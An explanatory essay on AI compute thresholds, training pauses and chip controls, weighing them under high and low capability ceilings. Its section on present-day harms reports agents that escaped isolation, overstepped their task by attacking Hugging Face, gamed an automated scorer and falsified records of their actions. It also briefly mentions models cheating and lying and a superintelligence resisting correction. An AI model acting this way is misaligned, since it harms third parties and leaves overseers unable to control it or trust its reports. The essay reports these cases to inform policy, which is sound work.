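# Pauses, Compute Thresholds and Chip Controls under High and Low Ceilings on AI Capability

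## What are compute thresholds, training pauses and chip controls, and what is a capability ceiling?

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on text, images or other material. These calculations adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions become accurate. Running the finished model is called inference. Since about 2010, developers have made models more capable largely by using more calculation in training. People who worry about what such models might do have therefore looked for ways to limit that calculation, or the chips that carry it out. A compute threshold attaches legal duties to training runs above a certain size. A training moratorium, or pause, halts large runs for a fixed or indefinite period. Chip controls restrict who may buy or make advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them.

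Supporters of these limits usually argue that AI may reach superintelligence, meaning that it would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody knows whether it can. Progress may instead level off not far above the best models of late 2026, in which case a limit that seemed an easily justified precaution against superintelligence may look wasteful.

### Training compute and why regulators use it

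Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the total to the distance a car has traveled. A chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed.

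A developer can estimate the total number of operations in a training run in advance. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the words and word fragments it trains on), and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens comes to roughly 10^26 operations. The developer can also estimate the total from the hardware. If each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 25,000 chips reach the same total in 10^7 seconds, or a little under four months.

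Regulators settled on compute as a stand-in for capability mainly because capability is much harder to know beforehand. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating by capability and risk would be more direct. But governments often learn what a system can do only after it has been trained, or even released. Regulating by compute also spares most of the industry. By Belfield's count, only five to ten companies worldwide could carry out the largest training runs, and each of them only once or twice a year.

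Compute is also easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and finished models can be copied. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can also refuse to supply chips, and a few firms dominate several steps in making them.

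The measure has weaknesses. There is no agreed standard for what to count, and most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage on broad data, leaving out test runs and later refinement. Compute is also less closely tied to ability than to prediction error. Error falls smoothly as compute rises, but particular skills can appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, whose early versions scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic. Scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but the article replies that getting the answer entirely right is often what matters, as it is with a sum. Methods also improve, so a given ability needs less compute each year.

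### A threshold triggers duties, a cap forbids

Compute thresholds and compute caps can be set at the same level but have different effects. A developer who passes a threshold may continue training but takes on duties, such as reporting the run or testing the model for dangerous abilities, while one who reaches a cap must stop. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, not as the sole test of how dangerous a model is. Flagging a harmless model by mistake then does fairly little harm, because it only creates unnecessary paperwork, whereas a cap at the same level would have prevented the model from being built.

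A pause on training above a given size is a compute cap that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. A pause can also be based on what models can do, or apply only to named companies. In November 2026, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

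Chip controls apply before anyone has planned a particular training run. The best known are export controls, which stop companies from selling advanced chips to certain countries. Chips could also enforce the other limits. The mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues examine include physical limits on how chips connect to one another, so that nobody could assemble a cluster large enough to break a compute cap.

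### The law in December 2026

The first compute threshold in force anywhere was set by the United States in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, which required reporting on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a replacement. The FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal floor for AI legislation, was still a bill when *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on an updated version in November.

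The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk, which triggers evaluation and incident-monitoring duties. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. An amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* shows that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems and simplified paperwork for smaller firms, among other changes. The consolidated text of that date, which the Commission publishes in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still contains the 10^25 figure. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since enforcement began on August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict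 access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The European threshold of 10^25 operations already looks dated. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about twice that by Belfield's figures. Compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so, although Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when the state of the art makes that necessary.

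California adopted the American compute threshold in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The act took effect on January 1, 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which closes a loophole. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts a training run intended to pass the threshold, must publish a transparency report when they release the model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the act defines as the risk that a single incident could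 kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An Illinois statute modeled largely on the other two takes effect the same day. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law adds a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party.

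These laws set thresholds that mainly produce information, and none of them forbids a training run because of its size. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. The nearest thing to a cap is a proposal Newsom made on November 18, 2026. He asked for emergency shutdown powers over AI and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

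### Two calls to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but the laboratories did not pause.

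The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 has a narrower target and no end date. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support for going ahead.

A halt at GPT-4 would have held back real products whether or not superintelligence is possible. If it is impossible, a ban on superintelligence alone would forbid something nobody could build, and any harm would come from how governments enforced the ban and how much ordinary research they stopped by mistake. More recently, some company leaders have come to support slowing down, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, as Constantin (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*.

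### Three things that people call a ceiling

A capability ceiling is the highest level of ability that AI systems can reach, no matter how much anyone spends on them. People also use the term for two weaker claims, and they make mistakes in policy arguments when they confuse the three.

One of the weaker claims is that more compute brings falling returns. Scaling laws relate compute to prediction error, often in a form like L = E + aC^(−b), where L is the error, C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants fitted to data. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the error remaining above E, so each step would take ten times as much compute as the one before and reduce the error by slightly less. But we can't infer from this which abilities more compute would bring, and as the arithmetic example shows,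 a small drop in error can go with a large change in what a model can do.

The other weaker claim is that one method will plateau. Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that developers will exhaust the public supply between 2026 and 2032. Progress from training on human text could stall for that reason, and the plateau would look just like a ceiling until developers found another way to raise capability, such as model-generated data, private data, or reinforcement learning.

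The three claims have different implications for the limits. If returns are falling, each further gain depends on a bigger and more visible training run, so a limit on compute should be more effective. After a plateau, the successor method may need far less compute than the old one, and a threshold set for the old method could miss it. Belfield says the case for his own proposals would be much weaker if scaling laws failed or algorithms improved greatly. If there is a true ceiling, a limit has no dangers above it to prevent, though there may still be dangers below it.

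### The lowest ceiling still open

A ceiling cannot lie below what AI already does, which rules out much of what people once meant by AI hitting a wall. In 2026 models proved famous open problems in mathematics. Ziosi describes advances in fields from mathematics to coding as "striking", and notes that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. If all progress stopped tomorrow, models with these abilities would still exist and would keep getting cheaper to build and run. The lowest possible ceiling is therefore the frontier of late 2026, and a low ceiling means that capabilities level off there or not far above it.

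That frontier is uneven, and a ceiling could be too. A computer can check proofs, so developers can train a model on enormous numbers of them and reward each correct one. Nobody can check in the same way whether a model's advice to a government on a ten-year plan was sound. AI might surpass every mathematician but level off below a competent manager, which would leave it well short of superintelligence.

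Rapid progress is also poor evidence about whether the ceiling is high, meaning that superintelligence is reachable. Hashim and colleagues write that AI companies may be close to recursive self-improvement, which some people expect as early as the summer of 2027. Self-improvement could quickly carry AI far past human ability if the ceiling is high, but if the ceiling is low, AI would reach it sooner and stop there. The ceiling could also lie between these two assumptions, for instance if AI could match the best humans at almost everything without far exceeding them.

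Nobody can yet say whether the ceiling on AI capability is high or low, so it makes sense to judge an instrument under both assumptions. An instrument is robust if it does enough good under a high ceiling and little enough harm under a low one. To make "enough" more precise, suppose these are the only two cases. Let p be the probability of a high ceiling, G the net good the instrument does if the ceiling is high, and H the net harm it does if the ceiling is low. The instrument is worth having on average when pG > (1 − p)H, or equivalently when p > H/(G + H). If the possible good is 20 times the possible harm, a probability just under 5% is enough to justify the instrument; if the two are equal, the probability must be more than 50%. The lower this break-even probability is, the less people have to agree about the ceiling before they can agree on the instrument.

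An instrument can fail this test by doing too little good as well as by doing too much harm. For example, a rule requiring reports that nobody reads does almost no harm under a low ceiling, but also almost no good under a high one. H can also be negative. Today's models can already break into computer systems, so a limit that reduces such harm might have a net benefit even if capabilities never rise again.

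## What do these limits achieve if superintelligence is reachable?

Under a high ceiling, a compute limit mainly helps by delaying the most dangerous systems while people work out how to control them. The size of this benefit (G in the break-even formula) depends on whether the limit causes a delay and how valuable the extra time is.

### The argument from time

Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a system far more capable than people would reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. As Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a model's behavior emerges from training rather than being written by hand, and nobody can tell from the model's internal numbers how it would act in a situation unlike its training. Developers have also failed at easier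 versions of the problem. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden output, and some models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite efforts to prevent it.

Capability may grow faster than this understanding. Scher and colleagues think that recursive self-improvement could produce far superhuman AI within months or a few years. A mistake with AI that capable might be permanent, because a system that can outwit people can also stop them from correcting it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, made the same case in a March 2026 essay. He argues that if people accept that humanity will survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, but still reject slowing down, they are in effect planning to die in those scenarios.

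Governments can detect large training runs, so a limit on training compute can slow the growth of AI capability. Meanwhile, safety research continues on existing models and may catch up.

Experts disagree about how long a delay must be. Suppose that without a limit, safety researchers would be ready s years after the first dangerous system arrives. A delay of d years prevents the disaster only if s is above zero and at most d. If s is zero or less, the researchers would have been ready anyway, and if s is greater than d, the delay only postpones the disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. The economist Li Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that Amodei thinks this could give safety researchers another year or two. Carlsmith thinks the first few years would be the most valuable,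 because researchers would make the easiest safety discoveries first. Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a halt of decades, since nobody knows how hard alignment is.

One company or country can't gain much time by pausing alone. Leaders of other large AI companies soon backed Amodei's call for a slowdown (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*), and in November he disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that starts six months behind and initially draws about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries. That follower needs 12 months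 to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. Both periods are much shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind, which is why they want a treaty.

### Why the limits fall on training

A limit on training has to cover a small number of conspicuous projects, rather than every copy of a finished model, as a limit on use would. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), anyone with suitable chips can run the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

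Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors in a monitored data center can tell fairly easily whether someone is creating a new model, but would struggle to tell whether an existing one is doing something dangerous, such as research toward superintelligence. With the methods of 2025, training a model also requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. Inspectors could therefore let a data center keep serving customers while restricting it to cables too slow for training.

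This gap between training and use is also a reason to act early. If a finished model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate AI research, governments would have to control inference too, which would require far more intrusive monitoring. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to create this problem. That judgment looks less secure in late 2026, when Hashim and colleagues think companies may be close to recursive self-improvement. A training limit that began now might also require some control over how people use existing models.

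### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, have drafted the most detailed proposal for a limit of this kind, with treaty articles, commentary and precedents from arms control. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence until the world can develop it safely.

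The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would first have to show the coalition's technical staff the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only methods from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24.

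The ban line is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the one in California and New York. It would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, as well as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 (4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24). GPT-4 is far over it. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had passed the line. People could keep using these models but not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues set the line this low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better methods will make a future model trained with 10^24 operations more capable than today's models trained with the same compute.

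The coalition would have to know where the chips are to enforce the lines. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work to check how the chips were being used. If they couldn't verify a facility's use, its chips would have to be switched off. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onward, and could limit yearly production so that no country stockpiled enough for a sudden attempt to build superintelligence.

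The 16-chip cutoff follows from the training thresholds. At a realistic but optimistic rate of use, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. The limits are weakest against hidden clusters of medium size. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. At the same rate of use, 1,000 hidden chips would pass the ban threshold of 10^24 in under two weeks but need more than three years to reach 10^26. A cheater at that scale could therefore break the treaty long before matching today's largest legal runs.

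The most controversial part of the draft is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a limit on compute alone would gradually let dangerous models through. The ban therefore covers work on more capable or efficient general-purpose training, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and governments would watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The ban seems much harder to verify than a count of chips, because a few people can improve an algorithm without building anything visible by satellite.

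An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would run inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its director could change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Members would first respond to violators with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

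Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and that adopting it would mean giving up real benefits and the American lead. They also admit that the treaty depends on how AI is built now, and could stop working if a new method needed far fewer chips.

### Would rivals hold back?

A common objection to any such treaty is that each side will cheat. People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will.

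In his example, if your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that your country leads. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting order is better than one the rival leads but worse than one you lead. You therefore have good reason to rush if the rival does. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and a better position in the surviving worlds may not be worth that.

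Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on the outcomes, but doing so shows what the argument depends on. Suppose an order led by your country is worth 1 to you, one led by the rival 0.5, the mixed order 0.75 and extinction 0. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

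Each country's best move is to copy the other. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is more than about 46% likely to do the same. Even imperfect inspections help, because they raise that chance.

The result changes if a country sees its rival's victory as almost worthless. If the mixed order's value is halfway between those of the country's own order and its rival's, rushing becomes the best reply even to restraint once the rival's order is worth less than about a ninth of the country's own. Beliefs about AI matter at least as much. Carlsmith concedes that a government that sees no real risk of losing control of AI may rush whatever others do, and may not even want a mutual slowdown. A government that expects a low ceiling could reason in the same way, so two countries that disagree about the ceiling may see different payoffs from rushing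 and restraint.

### Carlsmith's doubts about restraint

Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint, and he thinks a large coalition could probably prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling compute. The harm he worries about most is that the means of restraint could concentrate power. A national regulator can approve or reject a product without making it, as aviation authorities do with aircraft, but no neutral body has that authority over the great powers. International restraint therefore tends toward a single shared AI project, or toward one country dominant enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestrained race could leave superintelligence in the hands of ten people or fewer. That risk makes the race look worse than the treaty, but the treaty's surveillance powers could still be dangerous.

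Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian states. A treaty could in principle preserve every country's relative position, but Carlsmith expects that the leader would often lose some or all of its lead, because it regulates itself more strictly or because its rivals use the time to catch up. He criticizes people in AI safety for dismissing this risk too quickly, since an authoritarian state with a decisive lead in AI might hold power permanently.

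Resuming development after a pause is also difficult, because someone must decide that the next step is safe. Within one country, a company can show its evidence to a regulator that keeps its secrets. But if the United States had to show China that a new model was safe, the evidence might include the model's most valuable methods, and American officials would assume that any Chinese inspector would pass them on. Any secret Chinese project could then use those methods, which would shorten the time that a pause could last. The countries could share everything, but the leader would then give up its lead in algorithms. They could also agree to a pause with no provision for resuming development, but Carlsmith thinks that would make restraint less useful and harder to agree on. The MIRI draft already has this problem, because it lets foreign inspectors examine the code and data of medium-sized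 training runs. Its council acts only by consensus, so either country could also block the end of the ban.

### The overhang objection

A pause might also make later progress more dangerous. While it lasts, engineers keep improving chips and methods, and companies may build more data centers. When it ends, developers can use all of this at once, and capabilities might advance in months as much as they otherwise would have in years. People call this possible jump an overhang. After the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, it became a central issue in the debate over whether a pause would backfire.

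AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists the conditions under which a limit on training compute would cause such a jump. Either the limit must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it, and they must then be able to catch up with where they would have been. A limit could end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or news of a rival's progress alarms the government. If it stays in force and nobody can evade it, there would be no jump, even if developers could catch up quickly without it.

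It is less clear how far developers would catch up after a pause. If progress follows an underlying curve of hardware and ideas, they would return to that curve as soon as the pause ended. If progress instead resumed at its old pace, a two-year pause would leave everyone two years behind for good. AI Impacts expects an outcome between these extremes. Developers learn from each large run how to do the next, so a run of 10^28 operations would go better for a team that had done one of 10^27 a year before. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, talent and data, and they help with research. A pause interrupts all of these, which makes a full catch-up unlikely. AI Impacts therefore considers the usual form of the objection far too strong. The objection clearly does not apply to some other ways of slowing AI, such as raising the price of compute.

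Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, objects to short pauses for a different reason. He thinks safety work is most useful during a "critical window", when models are close enough to the danger for researchers to study it and get useful help from the models. Suppose that capability, on some scale, doubles every year and that the window runs from 100 to 200, so developers cross it in one year. A six-month pause at level 25 delays the window by six months, but developers still cross it in a year, or less if they are catching up after the pause. If a limit instead halves the rate of growth throughout the window, they take two years. On this view, a six-month pause at the level of GPT-4 in 2023 would have delayed the critical window without lengthening it. The catch-up effect fades if the window is far enough away, and Calero grants that a full pause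 could still be right if, for instance, danger arrives abruptly and without warning.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models the same situation and reaches a partly different result. In Gan's scenario, keeping a powerful model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every gain in capability. A 12-month pause at the start, in which nobody learns anything about safety, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points from 75%. The pause helps because compute keeps growing, so the developer afterward moves through the later capability levels faster and spends fewer months exposed to the risk at each. A pause that begins after about month 13 of the 18-month climb in capability raises the risk, because the developer then has a more dangerous model in use while it waits.

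Calero treats months near the danger as a chance to prepare, while Gan, in this version of the model, treats them only as exposure. On both views, then, such months are worth having only if people do useful safety work in them. When Gan moves the compute freed by the pause into safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls by 21 to 68 percentage points across ten versions of the model. These figures rest on assumptions about how hazardous AI is and how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. The small gain from an idle pause also depends on the risk of each advance rising at most in proportion to its speed. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, as people who worry about overhangs believe, the catch-up after a pause could add risk.

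The largest estimates of a jump concern a pause that lets hardware grow. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040 while the deal restrained software. AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make a later burst of self-improvement about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the burst would be about 25 times as fast, and a year's progress could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the burst would be about 600 times as fast, and the same progress could take less than a day.

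As a remedy, the plan has each country put its data centers where the other can destroy them in response to cheating. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the attack, since it would expect to lose its own data centers in return. Forethought leans toward the opposite approach of stopping hardware growth and letting software advance slowly. How much the faster burst matters depends on the risk of extinction without a deal. If that risk is already 99%, speed can hardly make things worse, but if it is 10% and compute would otherwise have been too scarce for a burst, the stored-up hardware could make things much worse.

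An overhang can also undermine a pause that is still in force. Calero notes that as the overhang grows, reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper, more countries and companies can do it, and each has more to gain by cheating. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models this for two rival countries. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs neither country more than it gains from the agreement. In the paper's example, compute doubles every six months, and the time a follower would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to under six after two years. The shorter warning time requires more monitoring, which after about 19 months costs too much for the agreement to continue. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. Gan offers these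 figures as illustrations, but they suggest that an agreement that lets chips accumulate needs ever better inspections to last.

### When a lifted limit leaves no jump

Governments can keep the overhang down by also limiting research and chip production, as the MIRI draft does. The overhang may also shrink by itself. Calero notes that if a limit lasts for years, companies may buy fewer chips, and chipmakers may then progress more slowly because they improve largely through practice and volume. Governments could also raise the limit gradually so that a large overhang never builds up.

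Calero adds that progress may taper off for other reasons, as chips approach physical limits, new algorithms become harder to find, or large training runs become impractical. If a slowly rising limit stays in place until then, it will eventually allow everything developers could do without it, and lifting it will change nothing.

Suppose that without a limit, the effective compute of the largest training run (training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods) grows tenfold a year for six years, then stops at a million times today's level. Under a limit that allows only tenfold growth every three years, the largest run would reach 100 times today's level by year six. If the limit ended then, developers could jump 10,000-fold. If it stayed in place, the gap would shrink and close by year 18. A limit fixed at today's level would leave a millionfold gap from year six on, however long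 it lasted, so Calero's reply works for a rising limit but not for a fixed ban that ends all at once.

A capability ceiling also restricts how far AI can jump when a pause ends. If the ceiling is low, the jump is small and the overhang objection is much weaker. If it is high, the jump could lead straight to superintelligence, so the objection is strongest in the case that makes people want a limit. Even a limit held to the end would only delay superintelligence if developers can reach it before progress tapers off. If superintelligence takes 10,000 times today's effective compute, they would reach it in four years without the limit and in 12 with it. That leaves eight more years for safety work, but only two if the government dropped the limit in year six and developers caught up at once.

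## What do they achieve if capabilities level off?

Under a low ceiling, there is no superintelligence for a compute limit to delay. The limit's effect then depends on where it lies relative to the ceiling and on how much harm existing models can do.

### Where the cap lies

If reaching the ceiling takes a training run of 10^27 operations with the best current methods, a cap at 10^28 would block nothing useful. A developer might still want to try a larger run, since nobody would yet know that capabilities had leveled off, but it would waste money. The cap's only burden is compliance, which can be substantial. Under the MIRI draft, for example, owners of all but small clusters would have to move their chips into monitored facilities even if the cap never stopped a run.

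If capabilities level off at 10^27, a cap at 10^26 would block real benefits, because developers could use only a tenth of the compute they need to reach the ceiling. The economic loss would depend on how much people would gain from models between the cap and the ceiling. The cap would also prevent any harm that only those models could do, so it could still be worth having, but its supporters would have to justify it by dangers like cyberattacks rather than human extinction. It would also keep anyone from discovering that progress stops at 10^27, so people could go on believing that superintelligence lies just past the cap.

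Once developers have reached the ceiling, still larger training runs are no longer worthwhile, so a pause on them has almost no effect, good or bad. Developers would still want to train models of the same size or smaller, to add recent information or to make them cheaper to run. A much lower limit would stop that work too. The MIRI draft bans training above a threshold so low that, under a low ceiling, it would mostly prevent companies from replacing products that people already use.

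A compute threshold is most useful below the ceiling, which is also where a cap does the most damage. A threshold set there covers the best models without stopping anyone from building them, and a law like California's would become a permanent and fairly cheap form of product regulation. It would stay useful only as long as models at the ceiling still took that much compute to train. If the threshold is above the ceiling, no useful model ever triggers it and regulators learn nothing.

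These positions are less distinct if returns fall gradually. There is then a range of compute in which another tenfold increase is no longer worth its price, rather than an exact amount at which progress stops.

### Harm at present capability

At least three dangers do not depend on further progress in AI. Attackers can use models to break into computer systems, models can help someone make a biological weapon, and agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) can act against their developers' instructions.

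The best documented case of the last kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

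A flaw in the test made the exercises impossible to solve for many of these agents, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway. Some also falsified records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

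Three investigators did this work in six days at OpenAI's offices, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt about what happened overall, because the investigators had more than a thousand transcripts that included the reasoning of the agents under investigation. The setting was unusual, since OpenAI had asked those agents to hack something, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

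According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company never intended to release the model that mainly drove the attack, so a rule that takes effect at release would have missed it. The agents also achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. One of them took charge and assigned work to hundreds of others. Even if individual models stopped improving, companies and attackers could still run more copies, so the possible harm could keep growing.

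### What still helps once the models exist

A limit on training does little about a model that already exists, especially once its weights are public. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. Under a low ceiling, the leaders would stop advancing and the followers would soon catch up.

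Before anyone reaches the ceiling, a delay of a few months could still give defenders time to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this as a reason to test models before release. A training limit is a cruder way to get the same delay, because it also keeps better tools from defenders.

Chip controls are still somewhat useful, because models need chips to run as well as to train. The controls can limit how many agents a hostile government or group runs at once, though they can't stop it from running a few. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, since people can download open models or pay to use a company's model online.

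Other measures address the harm more directly. Developers can monitor and properly isolate their agents, including those they use only internally. If companies have to report incidents, others can learn from them. To reduce the biological danger, governments can require synthetic DNA companies to screen orders and can track dangerous materials, because an attacker with a model's advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies need help to find and fix their software flaws, because most of them can't afford a security team. None of these measures requires knowing how much compute went into a model.

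### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor had already made a general case for this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because organizations are slow to adopt new technology. The AI they have in mind is far more advanced than today's, so they don't assume a low ceiling in the strict sense. But they doubt it will do much better than trained people at tasks such as political forecasting, where they think much of the error is unavoidable. Their policy advice applies at least as well if progress stops sooner.

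They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licenses for building models and bans on publishing weights. They consider these policies brittle because safety would depend on a single barrier. Many organizations already know how to train capable models, states can easily afford it, and the cost keeps falling. If the weights of one powerful model leaked, or an adversary learned to train its own, a society that relied on that barrier would have few other defenses.

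The barrier can also create new weaknesses. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, many products will depend on the same model and share its flaws, much as many computers in the 2000s shared the flaws in Microsoft Windows that let worms spread. Only those companies' employees would have the deep access to the models that safety research requires.

In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add that a single breakthrough in cheap training could undo nonproliferation. They say AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons depend on. That is too strong for the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips that only a few firms can make, but it is closer to the truth for running a finished model, which matters most under a low ceiling.

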